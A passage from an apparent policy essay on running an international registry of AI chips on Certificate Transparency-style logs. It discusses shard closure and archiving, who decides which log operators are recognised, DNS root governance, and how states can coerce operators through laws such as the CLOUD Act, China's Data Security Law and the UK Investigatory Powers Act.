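2. On 1 August Yeti 2025 is past its cut-off of 24 July. The Google receipt meets the demand for a currently accepted log. The Yeti receipt is dated 1 June, before the cut-off, so it still counts towards the total of two. The certificate passes and the website's owner has nothing to do.
3. Suppose that Chrome then retired the Google log as well, on 10 August. The certificate would still have two receipts but none from an accepted log. It would fail, and the owner would have to replace it 20 days early.

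A new certificate issued on 1 August with receipts from the same two logs would fail immediately, because its Yeti receipt would be dated after the cut-off, leaving only one receipt that counted.

If Chrome had rejected Yeti 2025 outright, the June certificate would have failed too. O'Brien (2020) explained in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome did not reject CT2 after the break-in because doing so would also have made certificates fail, in this case millions of them. He instead set a cut-off at the moment the log stopped taking entries, about a day after the break-in. Corey Bonnell asked why Chrome would count receipts from a day when an intruder might have held the key. O'Brien answered that the cut-off was meant to be fair to authorities that had included enough receipts in good faith. Chrome relies on the receipt from the other, still accepted log to show that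 a certificate is public.

A thief with CT2's key could therefore have signed a receipt and dated it to April 2020, and Chrome would have counted it towards the total. The thief would still have needed a genuine receipt from an accepted log, and getting one would have made the certificate public. Ayer says the total exists mainly to make careless authorities include spare receipts.

A log operator's mistake sometimes harms websites. In 2025 some DigiCert shards accepted certificates that expired after the end of the shards' published period, because DigiCert had set them up to do so. Apple's software checks that period and rejected the receipts for these certificates, so the certificates failed on Apple devices, according to SSLMate, Ayer's company. Chrome does not check the period.

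### How operators close a shard

When a shard's period ends, the operator stops accepting entries, publishes a final tree head, lets others copy the contents, and switches the log off. In practice, the copying has depended on volunteers.

Google keeps copies of many old logs, but Valsorda argued in *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (2025) that this was not sustainable forever. He proposed storing old logs at the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. His firm, Geomys, now maintains ct-archive, which contains a directory of archived logs and tools for archiving logs.

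DigiCert announced on 6 January 2026 that it would shut down its Nessie 2025 and Yeti 2025 logs on 19 January. A volunteer had just archived Yeti 2025 but was struggling to archive Nessie 2025, because DigiCert limited how fast anyone could download it. DigiCert raised the limit, and the archive was complete by 12 January, according to Roos (2026), in *Nessie 2025 and Yeti 2025 shutdown*.

The same difficulty returned in May, when Roos (2026), in *DigiCert*, gave nine days' notice that DigiCert would switch off more old shards on 4 June. Valsorda asked DigiCert to archive the two from the second half of 2025, which nobody had copied. A week later, with one day left, he calculated that copying them himself would take 4 million requests each, or about 46 days per shard at one request a second. DigiCert then postponed the closure of those two shards and raised its request limit, and Valsorda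 finished the download in four days. Without his efforts, the public archive would have lacked both shards. DigiCert promised longer notice in future.

Valsorda's archive of the second-half 2025 shard of his own log, Tuscolo, exceeded the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 gigabytes per item. Geomys, the log's operator, instead offered it as a torrent, which people download from whoever is currently sharing a copy. Geomys promised to share it "for the foreseeable future" (Valsorda, 2026, *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*). If nobody else keeps a full copy, an archive meant to outlive the log depends on the log's operator.

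Geomys also switched the shard off while Chrome still listed it as Usable, which Chrome's policy forbids. Ayer objected that this would set off false alarms at monitors, and that a new monitor could no longer check for unexpired certificates in the final tree without downloading the whole torrent. Geomys put the readable part back online. DeBlasio apologised for not explaining Chrome's timetable, which was still manual, and said he was reviewing code to reject shards automatically a week after their period ended. IPng paused its closures until the matter was settled. Under its own schedule, it waits at least two weeks after a shard's period ends before archiving it, and two more before taking it offline.

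Let's Encrypt closed some shards after their period had ended and others before. Aas (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt would stop adding to Oak, its older type of log, on 30 November 2025 and shut it down on 28 February 2026. In January, McPherrin (2026), in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*, confirmed that Chrome had already rejected the 2025 shards and that Let's Encrypt was shutting down its 2025 Oak shards. The 2026 Oak shards would also shut down after February, although certificates in them could still be valid for months. Ayer had asked Chrome to retire the 2026 shards before they went offline. The certificates could keep working because they had receipts from other logs and would soon expire.

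### Keeping chip records after a log closes

Operators can discard a CT shard once its certificates have expired, but chips have no expiry date. A chip's owner may use it for years and then sell it, and an inspector may want to know who held it long before the sale. The chip's record would have to remain available after the shard that contains it is discarded, and perhaps after the shard's operator is gone.

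A registry could carry holdings forward, as a bookkeeper opens a new ledger with the closing balances of the old one. In an invented example, the operator's shard for 2028 would begin with one entry for each chip still in existence:

```
2027 shard, entry 310      chip A17    maker sells to dealer
2027 shard, entry 9,120    chip A17    dealer sells to firm B
2028 shard, entry 41       chip A17    held by firm B (2027 shard, entry 9,120)
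```

An inclusion proof for entry 9,120 would not rule out a later sale in the 2027 shard. Counting the chips would give a rough check on the entries carried forward. If the 2027 shard opened with 400,000 chips, and during the year makers added 150,000 and owners scrapped 10,000, the 2028 shard should open with 540,000. An opening total of 539,000 would mean 1,000 chips had disappeared from the record. The count would not reveal a chip listed under the wrong holder, so it would be safer for other operators to build the opening list themselves from a full copy and compare the results.

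Several operators would have to change over together. If the maker's sale of chip A17 was in an American operator's log and the dealer's sale was in a Swiss one, each operator might carry forward its own latest entry, and the chip would start the year with two recorded holders. The operators would need to stop accepting entries at the same moment, wait until every entry they had issued a receipt for was in a tree, and merge their lists before opening the new shards.

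Some faults will occur before the end of the year. After a failure like Venafi's, the operators could restart from the last tree head that all monitors shared. Venafi's was from 16:42 and covered 90,155 entries, so only 12 of the 90,167 entries would have needed checking and recording again. After a failure like Yeti 2022's, everyone would still have the damaged entry, but nobody could prove that it was in the tree. If it recorded a large shipment, the registry would have to rely on another operator's log or on the signatures of the buyer and seller. When software errors put wrong data into IPng's log in 2025, IPng opened a replacement shard. A chip registry could do the same, but it would first have to settle what the wrong entries should have been.

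Chrome's treatment of retired logs would be a poor fit for a chip registry. Chrome can tolerate a backdated receipt signed with a stolen key because the certificates that might use one soon expire, but someone could present a backdated chip receipt ten years later. The registry could instead require an inclusion proof against the shard's final tree head. A forger could not produce one for a fake entry, because nothing can be added to a tree whose root is already fixed. Each proof would be small enough to keep with the chip's sale papers. Cloudflare Radar's *Certificate Transparency for DigiCert Yeti2024 Log* lists about 1.5 billion entries for that closed shard, so a proof for one entry needs at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

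This works only if people outside the operator keep the final tree head, since the operator could otherwise sign a different one later. Tree heads are tiny, so every participating government could store every final tree head. The operator could also destroy the signing key after closing the shard, though outsiders could not easily confirm that no copy remained.

The full entries would be harder to keep than the tree heads. Volunteers can archive CT logs only because the contents are public, but a chip registry might publish only hashes. It would then need to appoint archivists with access to the confidential entries, in more than one country if governments did not trust each other to preserve them. If the operator added a random number to each entry before hashing it, the archivists would have to preserve those numbers too, because without them an inspector could not match an old entry to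 its hash, even with the right tree head. Storage space would probably not be a problem, since there are far fewer AI chips than certificates.

Even public archives take some effort to use. In *Parsing & Accessing Shutdown Shards from Internet Archieve*, umar (2026) had downloaded part of Yeti 2025 but could not work out how to extract the entries until McPherrin pointed to the right software. A chip registry could require at least one foreign archivist to download everything, rebuild the tree and obtain the same final root before an operator is allowed to switch off a shard.

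## Who decides which operators are recognised

Google can put any CT log out of use by changing one file, the list of logs that Chrome accepts. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* allows the Chrome team to remove a log "at any time, and for any reason". The eight operators that Chrome recognises are based in at least three countries, but Google alone decides whether Chrome counts their receipts.

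Removing a log works as a sanction because, when someone visits a site, Chrome rejects its certificate if it lacks valid receipts. Certificate authorities therefore have little reason to use a log that Google has dropped, even though Chrome's policy does not treat issuing a certificate without valid receipts as an offence.

Adding operators does not dilute the power of whoever keeps the recognised list. If ten operators in ten countries ran a chip registry's logs and one government kept the list, that government could drop nine of them. It could not sign receipts for the existing operators, because it would not hold their keys. But under a rule requiring receipts from two operators, it could add two that it controlled and have them sign receipts for entries that nobody else had seen.

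### How Google and Apple choose logs

A new operator applies to Google by opening a public ticket. By doing so it asserts that it is organisationally independent of every operator already on the list, and it must tell Google if that changes. The operator must then accept test certificates from Google's monitoring system, so that Google can check whether they appear in the tree on time.

Apple runs its own programme with similar criteria:

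| | Chrome | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 99 per cent for each type of request, over 90 days | 99 per cent, "as measured by Apple" |
| Adding entries | Within the promised delay, which is at most 1 minute for static logs | Within the promised delay, which is at most 24 hours for older logs and 1 minute for static ones |
| Consistency | Append-only, and the same from every point of view | No conflicting views of the tree |
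| Authorities whose certificates the log takes | All that Chrome trusts by default, unless Google accepts a restriction | All that Apple trusts |
| Reporting | Incidents and downtime, on a public mailing list | 45 days' notice of changes to the types of certificate accepted |

Chrome's uptime rule dates from March 2024 (Ibarra Lopez, 2023, *New availability requirements for logs trusted by Chrome*). It allows each type of request to fail for 21.6 hours in 90 days. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes what happens after a suspected breach. Chrome's security engineers take turns on duty and aim to respond within 24 hours. The engineer on duty first checks whether Google's own monitoring is at fault, and may then contact the operator. A public discussion follows, and before retiring a log the team checks what removing it would break.

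Google explains in its guide to log states that it cannot tell deliberate breaches from accidental ones, so it treats serious or sustained breaches as the worst kind and retires the log. In practice it has been more flexible. When Google began to measure each type of request separately, it found that logs were less reliable than it had hoped. Carlos Ibarra Lopez told operators that Chrome would not act on these existing faults unless they got worse, but that new logs would have to meet the full standard from the start. That was sensible for the web, which needed the old logs. In a chip registry, a country that joined late would probably see the same leniency as favouritism towards the founders.

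Google was stricter with WoSign, the Chinese certificate authority. It refused to recognise one of WoSign's logs because the log's uptime had fallen below 99 per cent. This decision was separate from the removal of a WoSign log in 2018 over missing entries. Chrome's rules at the time let authorities use receipts from a log that was still awaiting a decision, at their own risk. Google then announced that no receipts from the refused log would count, including those already issued, so any certificate that needed one of them would fail in Chrome. The certificate's owner could get a new certificate, but a chip buyer in this position would have to persuade a recognised operator to record a sale that had already happened.

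Google also runs logs and a certificate authority, so it judges its own logs and those of its competitors. Gurleen Grewal of Google's certificate authority wrote in March 2026 that her unit and the Chrome team operate independently and are "organizationally far apart". Google publishes the uptime figures it uses to judge logs, including daily figures since March 2026 (DeBlasio 2026, *Additional log compliance monitoring data available*). Operators can compare these figures with their own records. But the figures come from Google's monitors, and a government that suspected Google of bias would want measurements from another source.

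### Who else depends on Google's list

Firefox uses Google's list too. Mozilla tells log operators to apply through Google's programme, though it keeps the right to disqualify logs on its own. In February 2026, DeBlasio confirmed in Wilson's thread about Mozilla's policy that Mozilla had asked for and received Google's permission to use the list.

Apple's separate list limits Google's power somewhat. Certificates have to work in both companies' browsers, so certificate authorities need logs that are usable on both lists, as agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* explains. Either company can make a log much less useful by dropping it, but can't make the other accept one.

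Some makers of phone apps had built Google's list into their own checks without asking. Their apps broke when Google changed the list, and Google found that this made necessary changes harder. *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists* (DeBlasio, 2026) announced in January that these apps would get a separate, frozen list, to which Google would add no more real logs. As the old logs closed, the apps would run out of receipts they could accept and refuse connections even to sites whose certificates were, in DigiCert's words, "valid and properly logged".

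Google added two "mimics" to the frozen list so that developers could keep their apps working. A mimic is a pair of keys with no log behind it. Google published the private keys, so anyone can sign a receipt that the apps will accept, and the apps' check no longer protects anybody. Google also planned to cut the apps off for up to four hours at a time between July and November 2026, to warn developers it could not reach. Google's *If your app relies on a 3rd-party CT enforcement library* forecast that every affected app would break before July 2027 unless its developer acted.

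Google had published rules against this use of its list, and it announced the change. But since April 2026 its server has sent different versions of the list to different kinds of program. A dishonest keeper of a chip registry's list could do this in secret, for example by sending one country's customs office a list with an extra operator. A signature would not prevent this, because the keeper could sign both versions. Publishing every new version of the list in a dedicated log, with witnesses in several countries, would make the deception much harder.

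### The DNS root servers

The internet's root servers have no list keeper with Google's power. They are the top level of the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run them. Nine are American, including NASA, the Defense Department and the Army Research Laboratory, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The machines are spread much more widely, across more than 2,000 sites around the world.

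In the late 1980s, Jon Postel, who managed the internet's names and numbers, arranged for the early root server operators to provide the service without contracts or payment. According to Huston (2025) in *The Governance of the Root of the DNS*, he appears to have looked for interest, competence and some geographic spread. Nobody has since defined a procedure for adding or removing an operator. Huston finds it worrying that the core of the DNS relies on the altruism of a few organisations that are not accountable to its users.

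In 2018 the operators' advisory committee proposed a new system of governance to ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates domain names. ICANN set up a working group, which adopted its final report on 18 February 2026. The group held 59 teleconferences over nearly four years, according to its chairman, Verd (2026), in *Root Server System Governance Working Group (GWG) Deliverables*. The report proposes a council with twelve seats for the operators, twelve for the registries that run domains such as .org and .fr, and three for liaisons from technical bodies. The council would have no authority over the operators until the last of three phases.

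The report still contains no removal procedure. At a March 2026 ICANN session, *Presenting the Functional Model for Root Server System Governance*, Verd said the future council would have to develop one. Only the operators and registries would have votes at first. If the council decided by simple majority and the twelve operators voted together, the registries could not outvote them.

ICANN's Board had received the report but did not plan to act on it at the March meeting or immediately afterwards. The Board's chair, Sinha (2026), in *Root Server System Governance Working Group Final Report and Deliverables*, thanked the group without promising to adopt its proposals. In its June minutes, the operators' committee (RSSAC, 2026) recorded no progress on the reform. It also reported that ICANN was closing a pilot programme to measure the root servers' performance, partly because of its cost and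 partly because few people had asked for the data. Without agreed measurements, a council would find it hard to remove an operator for poor service.

Huston, who took part in the working group as a liaison, blames its composition. Every root operator insisted on its own place in the group, and he thinks this made anything but a mild restatement of the status quo impossible. Chip registry operators would probably act the same way once they have staff, income and a government behind them, so the registry's founders should agree on how to remove an operator before they choose the first ones.

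Any removal rule would also have to apply to powerful governments. Shortly before the March meeting, the CircleID opinion piece *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?* warned that the reform would let a committee under a Californian corporation take root servers away from the American military, and predicted that the Trump administration would retaliate against ICANN. This is one commentator's prediction, but states would probably object at least as strongly if a committee could expel the operator that recorded their chips.

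The root servers have also worked for more than three decades without a removal rule, and SSAC (2025), ICANN's committee on security and stability, praises their "exemplary uptime record". But root operators only distribute a file that others write and sign, so a resolver (a server that looks up names for users) can check the file's signature whoever supplied it. Huston would have every resolver keep its own full copy, which would make the choice of operators much less important. A chip registry could distribute copies of old entries in the same way, because anyone can check a copy against a tree head, but the log operator decides whether to accept new entries and signs the receipts. A registry therefore needs some way to remove an operator that abuses this position.

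### What could take the browser's place

In a chip registry, removing an operator matters only if somebody refuses chips without valid receipts. Customs officers, who already inspect goods and can seize them, could hold a shipment until the importer showed receipts from two recognised operators. But they would not see a sale between two companies in the same country, and their government could order them to let a shipment through if it wanted the chips.

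Licensing authorities could act earlier by making receipts a condition of an export licence. This would work best for the country whose companies make the chips, since the buyer needs its approval. The exporting government would then decide in practice which operators were recognised, at least for its own exports. It would have much less influence over chips made elsewhere or already abroad.

Companies that rent computing power could ask the data centre for its chips' receipts and go elsewhere if it had none. That would cover chips long after their first sale. But a customer who wants cheap computing power has no obvious reason to refuse unregistered chips, whereas people who use a browser want it to block false websites. A state that runs its own data centres would not need to satisfy any customer.

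The closest equivalent to a browser would be the chip's firmware, the software built into it. The firmware could block large jobs unless the chip regularly received proof that a recognised log held its latest entry. This would cover chips sold domestically and chips in secret data centres, unless their owners altered the firmware. But the chip's maker would write the firmware and could choose which logs to recognise. Nvidia makes most AI chips, so it would then have power over the logs similar to Google's, and could also stop the chips from working. A rival state would be unlikely to buy chips on those terms if it could get others.

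The list would also have to change during the life of the chip. A chip with a fixed list would reject every new operator and might go on trusting one that had been caught lying. In *CT V2 log list issue, VERY URGENT* (方一格, 2026), an employee of a company that sells Android devices asked for help after the company missed the notice that Google was withdrawing the version of the list it used. The company's CT check was built into the devices' permanent memory, so it could not be updated by normal means.

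If a chip can update its list, the designers must decide what the chip does when no update comes. Chrome stops requiring receipts once its list is 70 days old. This does limited harm on the web, because the browser still checks certificates in other ways. If chips did the same, their owner could escape the registry by blocking updates for 70 days. If they stopped working instead, anyone who could block the updates could shut down a country's data centres. The choice would be less serious for customs offices, since an official could telephone the list keeper or accept a paper list.

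### Three ways to keep the list

A treaty body could keep one list for all members. Ideally, a receipt would have the same value everywhere, buyers in any country would know which operators to use, and one technical staff would test every log against published rules. The weakness is in how members would vote to remove an operator. A unanimity rule would let a state veto the removal of its own operator, while a majority rule would let a state with enough allies expel a rival's operator.

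The expelling state could also cause a real violation instead of inventing a charge. It could attack the rival's log over the network, or slow the traffic that reached it, until the log had been unavailable for 22 hours in 90 days, which would break an uptime rule like Chrome's. The treaty body could reduce this risk by measuring uptime from several countries and discounting failures that appeared from only one of them, although a large enough attack would cause failures in every country's measurements.

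With one list per state, each government would decide which operators its own customs and licensing officials accept. No state would have to trust an operator it considered a rival's tool, and none could be outvoted. Google and Apple show that separate lists can coexist. The cost of disagreement is also modest at first. Suppose an exporting and an importing country each require receipts from two operators on their own list:

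- If the lists have two operators in common, two receipts are enough for both countries.
- If they have one in common, the seller needs three receipts.
- If they have none in common, the seller needs four.

Issuing four receipts takes little effort, but each additional operator may see a confidential entry. The larger problem is that states could end up with different counts of each other's chips. A state could protect an operator that had been caught lying by keeping it on the national list and recording all domestic sales in that operator's log. Rival states would drop the operator and treat those chips as unrecorded, but they could not make the state use another log.

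The lists also might not have equal weight. Mozilla could have written its own list but chose to use Google's. Small states might also adopt the list of the country that supplied their chips, partly to save money and partly because they would need that country's approval anyway. If the United States dropped a Chinese operator, buyers in third countries might then stop using it, even though their own governments had no complaint. In that case, having one list per state would give the main exporter much of the power that a treaty body was supposed to share.

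The third design would allow removal only on cryptographic proof of misconduct, such as contradictory tree heads or evidence that the operator broke the promise in a receipt. Every member could check the proof and would have to drop the operator without a vote. A state could not protect its operator by disputing the facts, and a rival could not fabricate the evidence without stealing the operator's signing key. If the key were stolen, removal would still be right, because nobody should rely on a log whose key a foreign government holds.

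This rule would also remove honest operators. Venafi's contradictory tree heads would have counted as proof, although an outage caused them. Chrome's practice is similarly harsh, and a removed operator could presumably reapply with a new key.

The more serious weakness is that many abuses leave no proof. The refused WoSign log would have been safe under this rule, since poor uptime produces no contradictory signatures. DigiCert's CT2 log would also have been safe after the break-in, because nobody could show that the intruders had taken the key. An operator that refused all entries from a rival's companies, or passed confidential entries to its government, could stay on the list indefinitely. It could also hide a missing entry by refusing to supply the full contents of the tree. The rule covers only removal, so the members would still have to agree on which operators to admit.

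Some combination seems better than any of the three alone. Cryptographic proof that an operator broke the rules could lead to its automatic removal from every list, while states kept their own lists for matters that depend on trust. To check uptime and detect refused entries, the members could adapt Google's method and send each log test entries from several countries. These would have to look like real sales to the operator, or it could accept the tests and still refuse real entries. The tests would give all members evidence of some refusals, but they would still have to decide how many refusals justified removal.

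## Coercion by the state that can reach the operator

A log operator that refuses a company's entries, or passes them to a government, may be obeying an order. Jurisdiction here means the ways a state can compel an operator. The state may act through the operator's legal seat, servers, staff, parent company, suppliers or bank.

As with the Tuscolo log, several states can have jurisdiction over the same operator, but they cannot all obtain the same things from it. An operator could have its seat in Switzerland, servers in Germany, an American parent company, an account at a French bank and an engineer in London who can use the signing key.

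Switzerland could give orders directly to the operator, which is a Swiss subsidiary, and the United States could tell the parent company what to demand of it. German police could seize the servers in Germany, which hold the log entries and perhaps the key. Britain could order the engineer there to use the key. France could freeze the operator's money in its French bank, but the bank has no log entries to hand over.

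### What a state can demand

A state can order an operator to disclose entries, to falsify or omit them, to stop serving someone, or to keep silent about the order. The log reveals little of this:

| Demand | Trace in the log | How outsiders might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose entries | None | A leak, or a statement by the operator |
| Falsify or omit entries | Contradictory tree heads, or a receipt with no matching entry | They compare tree heads or ask for an inclusion proof |
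| Stop serving someone | At most, no new entries from that party | The party complains, or test entries fail |
| Keep silent about the order | None | A leak or a court ruling |

A log resists falsification better than it resists other forms of state coercion. If a government forces its operator to falsify the log, the operator may lose its recognition as soon as two parties compare tree heads and find a mismatch. The government may find it easier to order a domestic seller and buyer to report a false sale, which the operator would then record in good faith.

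An intelligence service could force an operator to disclose registry data for years without causing any of the log's proofs to fail. Disclosure is probably the demand states would make most often, because they would learn where a rival keeps its computing power and lose nothing unless somebody revealed the arrangement.

If an operator refuses a company's entries, the company will notice but may not learn why. When a state has ordered the refusal and requires the operator to keep the order secret, the operator has to give some other reason, such as a server fault. Some companies regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret order, and stop publishing it when one arrives. Log operators could do the same, though a court might treat the missing statement as a forbidden disclosure.

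### American, Chinese and British law

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute over warrants for data stored abroad. Courts could already order technology companies to disclose their customers' communications, but Microsoft had contested a warrant for data outside the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, the Supreme Court was about to decide the case when Congress made a ruling unnecessary by changing the law.

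The provision, in the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires any "provider of electronic communication service or remote computing service" to preserve, back up or disclose communications and customer records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control'* (2019) points out that the Act does not define those words. An American parent company probably has control of the entries on its Swiss subsidiary's servers if it can log in to them, but might not if it only owns shares in the subsidiary.

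The provision extends existing duties to data abroad, so the government still needs a warrant or another order under the older law. It covers only preservation and disclosure, and does not oblige a provider to falsify a record or to stop serving a customer.

A log operator that rents its servers from an American cloud company would gain little by arguing that it is not a provider of this kind, because the cloud company is one. The government could take the entries from the cloud company, and the operator might never find out. Encrypting the entries with a key that the cloud company does not have would protect them against this, but the operator must use the key on some machine, and whoever controls that machine can read the entries.

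Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored on the mainland to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities (DigiChina, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). The ban covers multinational companies with operations in China, according to Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021).

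A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine rises to between 1 and 5 million yuan, and the authorities can close the business or revoke its licence and fine the managers responsible up to 500,000 yuan each. Article 35 of the same law requires companies to cooperate when China's police and security services obtain data under it, and the fine for refusing is at most 500,000 yuan. The maximum fine for helping a foreign court is therefore ten times the maximum for refusing to help the Chinese police, though other Chinese laws may add to either penalty.

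Article 36 may not cover routine transfers of entries to a log operator abroad, because the operator is neither a court nor a police force. But Article 31 provides for separate rules on exporting "important data", and government departments draw up the catalogues of what counts as important. Those catalogues could easily include records of where China's AI chips are. If they did, a registry that wanted every operator to hold every entry would need Chinese permission to copy the entries abroad.

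A treaty could supply the approval, because Article 36 requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties and agreements that China has joined, among other rules. The founders of a chip registry could write the approval into the treaty, so that inspectors would not have to ask Beijing each time. China could still withdraw from the treaty, but leaving a request unanswered would break it.

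Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a British minister may order a postal or telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to assist with warrants and other authorisations, even before any have been issued. The minister must consider this order, called a technical capability notice, necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. The notice can require a company to remove encryption it applied itself. The minister can also give a notice to a person outside the United Kingdom and require action there.

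Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the company to comply with the notice and forbids the company and its employees from revealing that it exists, unless the minister permits it. The minister must consult the company before giving the notice, which lapses after two years unless the minister renews it or adds further requirements.

These notices concern access to data, and sections 253 and 255 do not mention signing false statements. Under the Act, the minister can also issue national security notices, which carry the same duty of silence and can require any steps the minister considers necessary for national security. A foreign government would worry about wording that broad. A log operator or its hosting company might count as a telecommunications operator, depending on the service, and the owner of a London server, such as the one that holds the Tuscolo log, could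 hardly rule that out.

Apple's dispute with the British government shows how long official secrecy about a notice can last. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an option that encrypts a customer's iCloud files with keys that Apple does not hold. Apple withdrew the option in Britain in February 2025, after The Washington Post reported the notice. The judges Singh and Johnson record that the government then asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to keep even the identities of the parties secret. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tribunal officially confirmed the notice on 19 November 2026, after almost two years. The tribunal has yet to hear arguments on whether the notice was lawful.

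The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain the ability to help the police, and that it never has direct access to Apple's systems. Apple says it has never built a back door and never will. According to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the order would have covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* says Britain withdrew this version after the US government objected, and issued another covering only British users.

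Outsiders learned of this order because somebody talked to a newspaper and because Apple's customers lost a feature. If a government ordered a log operator to copy confidential entries, the operator's customers would lose nothing they could see. A small operator also probably could not count on a foreign government to take its side.

### When two governments give opposite orders

An operator with ties to two rival states may be unable to obey both. An American cloud company could face this conflict if it ran a chip log through a subsidiary in Shanghai and kept the entries only on servers there.

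1. An American court issues a warrant to the parent company for a Chinese buyer's entries.
2. The parent can log in to the Shanghai servers, so the entries are in its control and their location is no defence.
3. The subsidiary asks the Chinese authorities for approval, and they refuse.
4. If the company hands over the entries, the subsidiary risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan and the loss of its licence. If it does not, the American court can hold the parent in contempt.

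The CLOUD Act's procedure for contesting a warrant that conflicts with foreign law applies only if the foreign state has an agreement with the United States under the Act, and China has none. An American judge could still weigh the conflict under older legal principles, but would not have to decide in the company's favour. Lawyers call Article 36 a blocking statute because it is meant to block foreign orders, though its main effect on a company caught between the two states is to add a second penalty. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) describes Article 36 alongside separate Chinese rules against foreign laws that reach into China.

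An operator that answers to two rival states may be harder to force into falsifying the log, since it could cite a prohibition in one country as grounds to refuse an order from the other. But this arrangement protects poorly against forced disclosure, because either state needs to succeed only once. An operator that clearly answers to one government is easier to plan around, because buyers know who may be reading its entries and can ask for a receipt from an operator elsewhere.

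### SWIFT and the copy in America

If the cloud company also kept a copy of the entries in the United States, the American court would not need the Shanghai servers. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, had this problem. In 2006 it carried about 11 million messages a day for about 7,800 institutions in 200 countries. It stored each message in both Europe and the United States so that either centre could take over if the other failed.

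Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the U.S. Treasury began to serve the American centre with administrative subpoenas, which it could issue without going to a judge. The Treasury's notice in the Federal Register, *Publication of U.S./EU Exchange of Letters and Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Representations* (2007), describes them as periodic demands for terrorism-related records that the centre kept in the ordinary course of business. The public learned of the subpoenas from the press in June 2006, almost five years after they began.

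SWIFT responded that it "has to comply with valid subpoenas". Belgium's privacy commission accepted that American and European law conflicted, but called it a "serious error of judgement" to expose a massive quantity of personal data to secret surveillance for years without independent control (reproduced at privacylawyer.ca, 2006). Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law* reports that the commission also found SWIFT had broken commitments to inform its clients or the Belgian authorities. EDRi's *Article 29 Working Party expressed its opinion in the SWIFT case* reports that the Working Party, a group of European data protection regulators, also found against SWIFT and demanded that the violations end immediately.

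In its reply, SWIFT (2006) denied breaking Belgian law. It argued that it only carried messages for the banks, which were responsible for the personal data in them, and that the Treasury had obtained everything on American soil. SWIFT had also negotiated limits under which the Treasury could search only for data relevant to terrorism investigations, and observers monitored the searches as they happened. SWIFT's lawyers had advised that a court challenge would probably fail, and SWIFT thought the Treasury would then have obtained the data without those limits.

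The two sides disagreed about SWIFT's duties, but neither denied that the United States could compel the American centre. SWIFT added that the contractual protections the commission recommended would not have stopped a subpoena. This seems right, and it applies equally to a chip registry, because an operator's contractual promise to keep entries confidential does not bind a government that orders their disclosure.

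In June 2007 the European Union acknowledged the Treasury's authority to subpoena the data, in return for American commitments on how the data would be used. SWIFT later opened a centre in Switzerland, and from the end of 2009 it kept messages between European banks out of the United States. This did not end American access to those messages, but the United States then had to negotiate with the EU for it. Since 2010 an agreement has required American requests to be checked by Europol, the EU's police agency.

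SWIFT has also had to stop serving customers. It is a Belgian company, so EU law binds it directly. In March 2012 the EU prohibited it from serving sanctioned Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them within days. It reconnected most of them in 2016, after Iran's nuclear agreement. In November 2018 the United States restored its own sanctions, and American officials warned that SWIFT could face penalties if it kept serving the sanctioned banks. The EU opposed these sanctions and had forbidden European companies to comply with them. SWIFT suspended some of the Iranian banks anyway, citing the stability of the financial system.

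The 2018 episode is the more troubling precedent for a chip registry. Belgium, where SWIFT has its legal seat, wanted the service to continue, but SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks under pressure from the United States, which could hurt its business. An operator in Switzerland or Singapore that depended on American customers and dollar payments might likewise refuse a Chinese buyer's entries without any order from its own government.

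### Pressure through suppliers and banks

A state can also put pressure on an operator indirectly, through the companies the operator depends on. The International Criminal Court, in The Hague, tries people for war crimes and similar offences. The United States is not a member. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the Court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, and the Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned. American companies are barred from providing services to people under these sanctions.

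In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the Court, and that it had been in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Khan was cut off according to both accounts, but neither makes clear whether Microsoft or the Court disconnected him. That autumn the Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

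The same method would work on a log operator. If the United States sanctioned the engineer who maintained a log, the log would not be under sanctions, but the American companies that provided her email, cloud account and the site where she downloaded software updates would have to cut her off. The operator would need other staff who could run the log without her.

A private party can also put pressure on an operator through the courts. AFRINIC, a non-profit company in Mauritius, runs the registry of which organisations in Africa hold which internet addresses. In 2021 a customer persuaded a Mauritian court to freeze AFRINIC's bank accounts.

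The customer was Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles-registered company owned by the Chinese entrepreneur Lu Heng. It held more than 6 million AFRINIC addresses and leased them out, mostly to customers in China, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group. AFRINIC charged about $10,000 a year for addresses that could bring in $14 million. AFRINIC accused Cloud Innovation of using them outside Africa and for purposes not stated in its application. Cloud Innovation answered that the rules contained no such restriction when it received the addresses.

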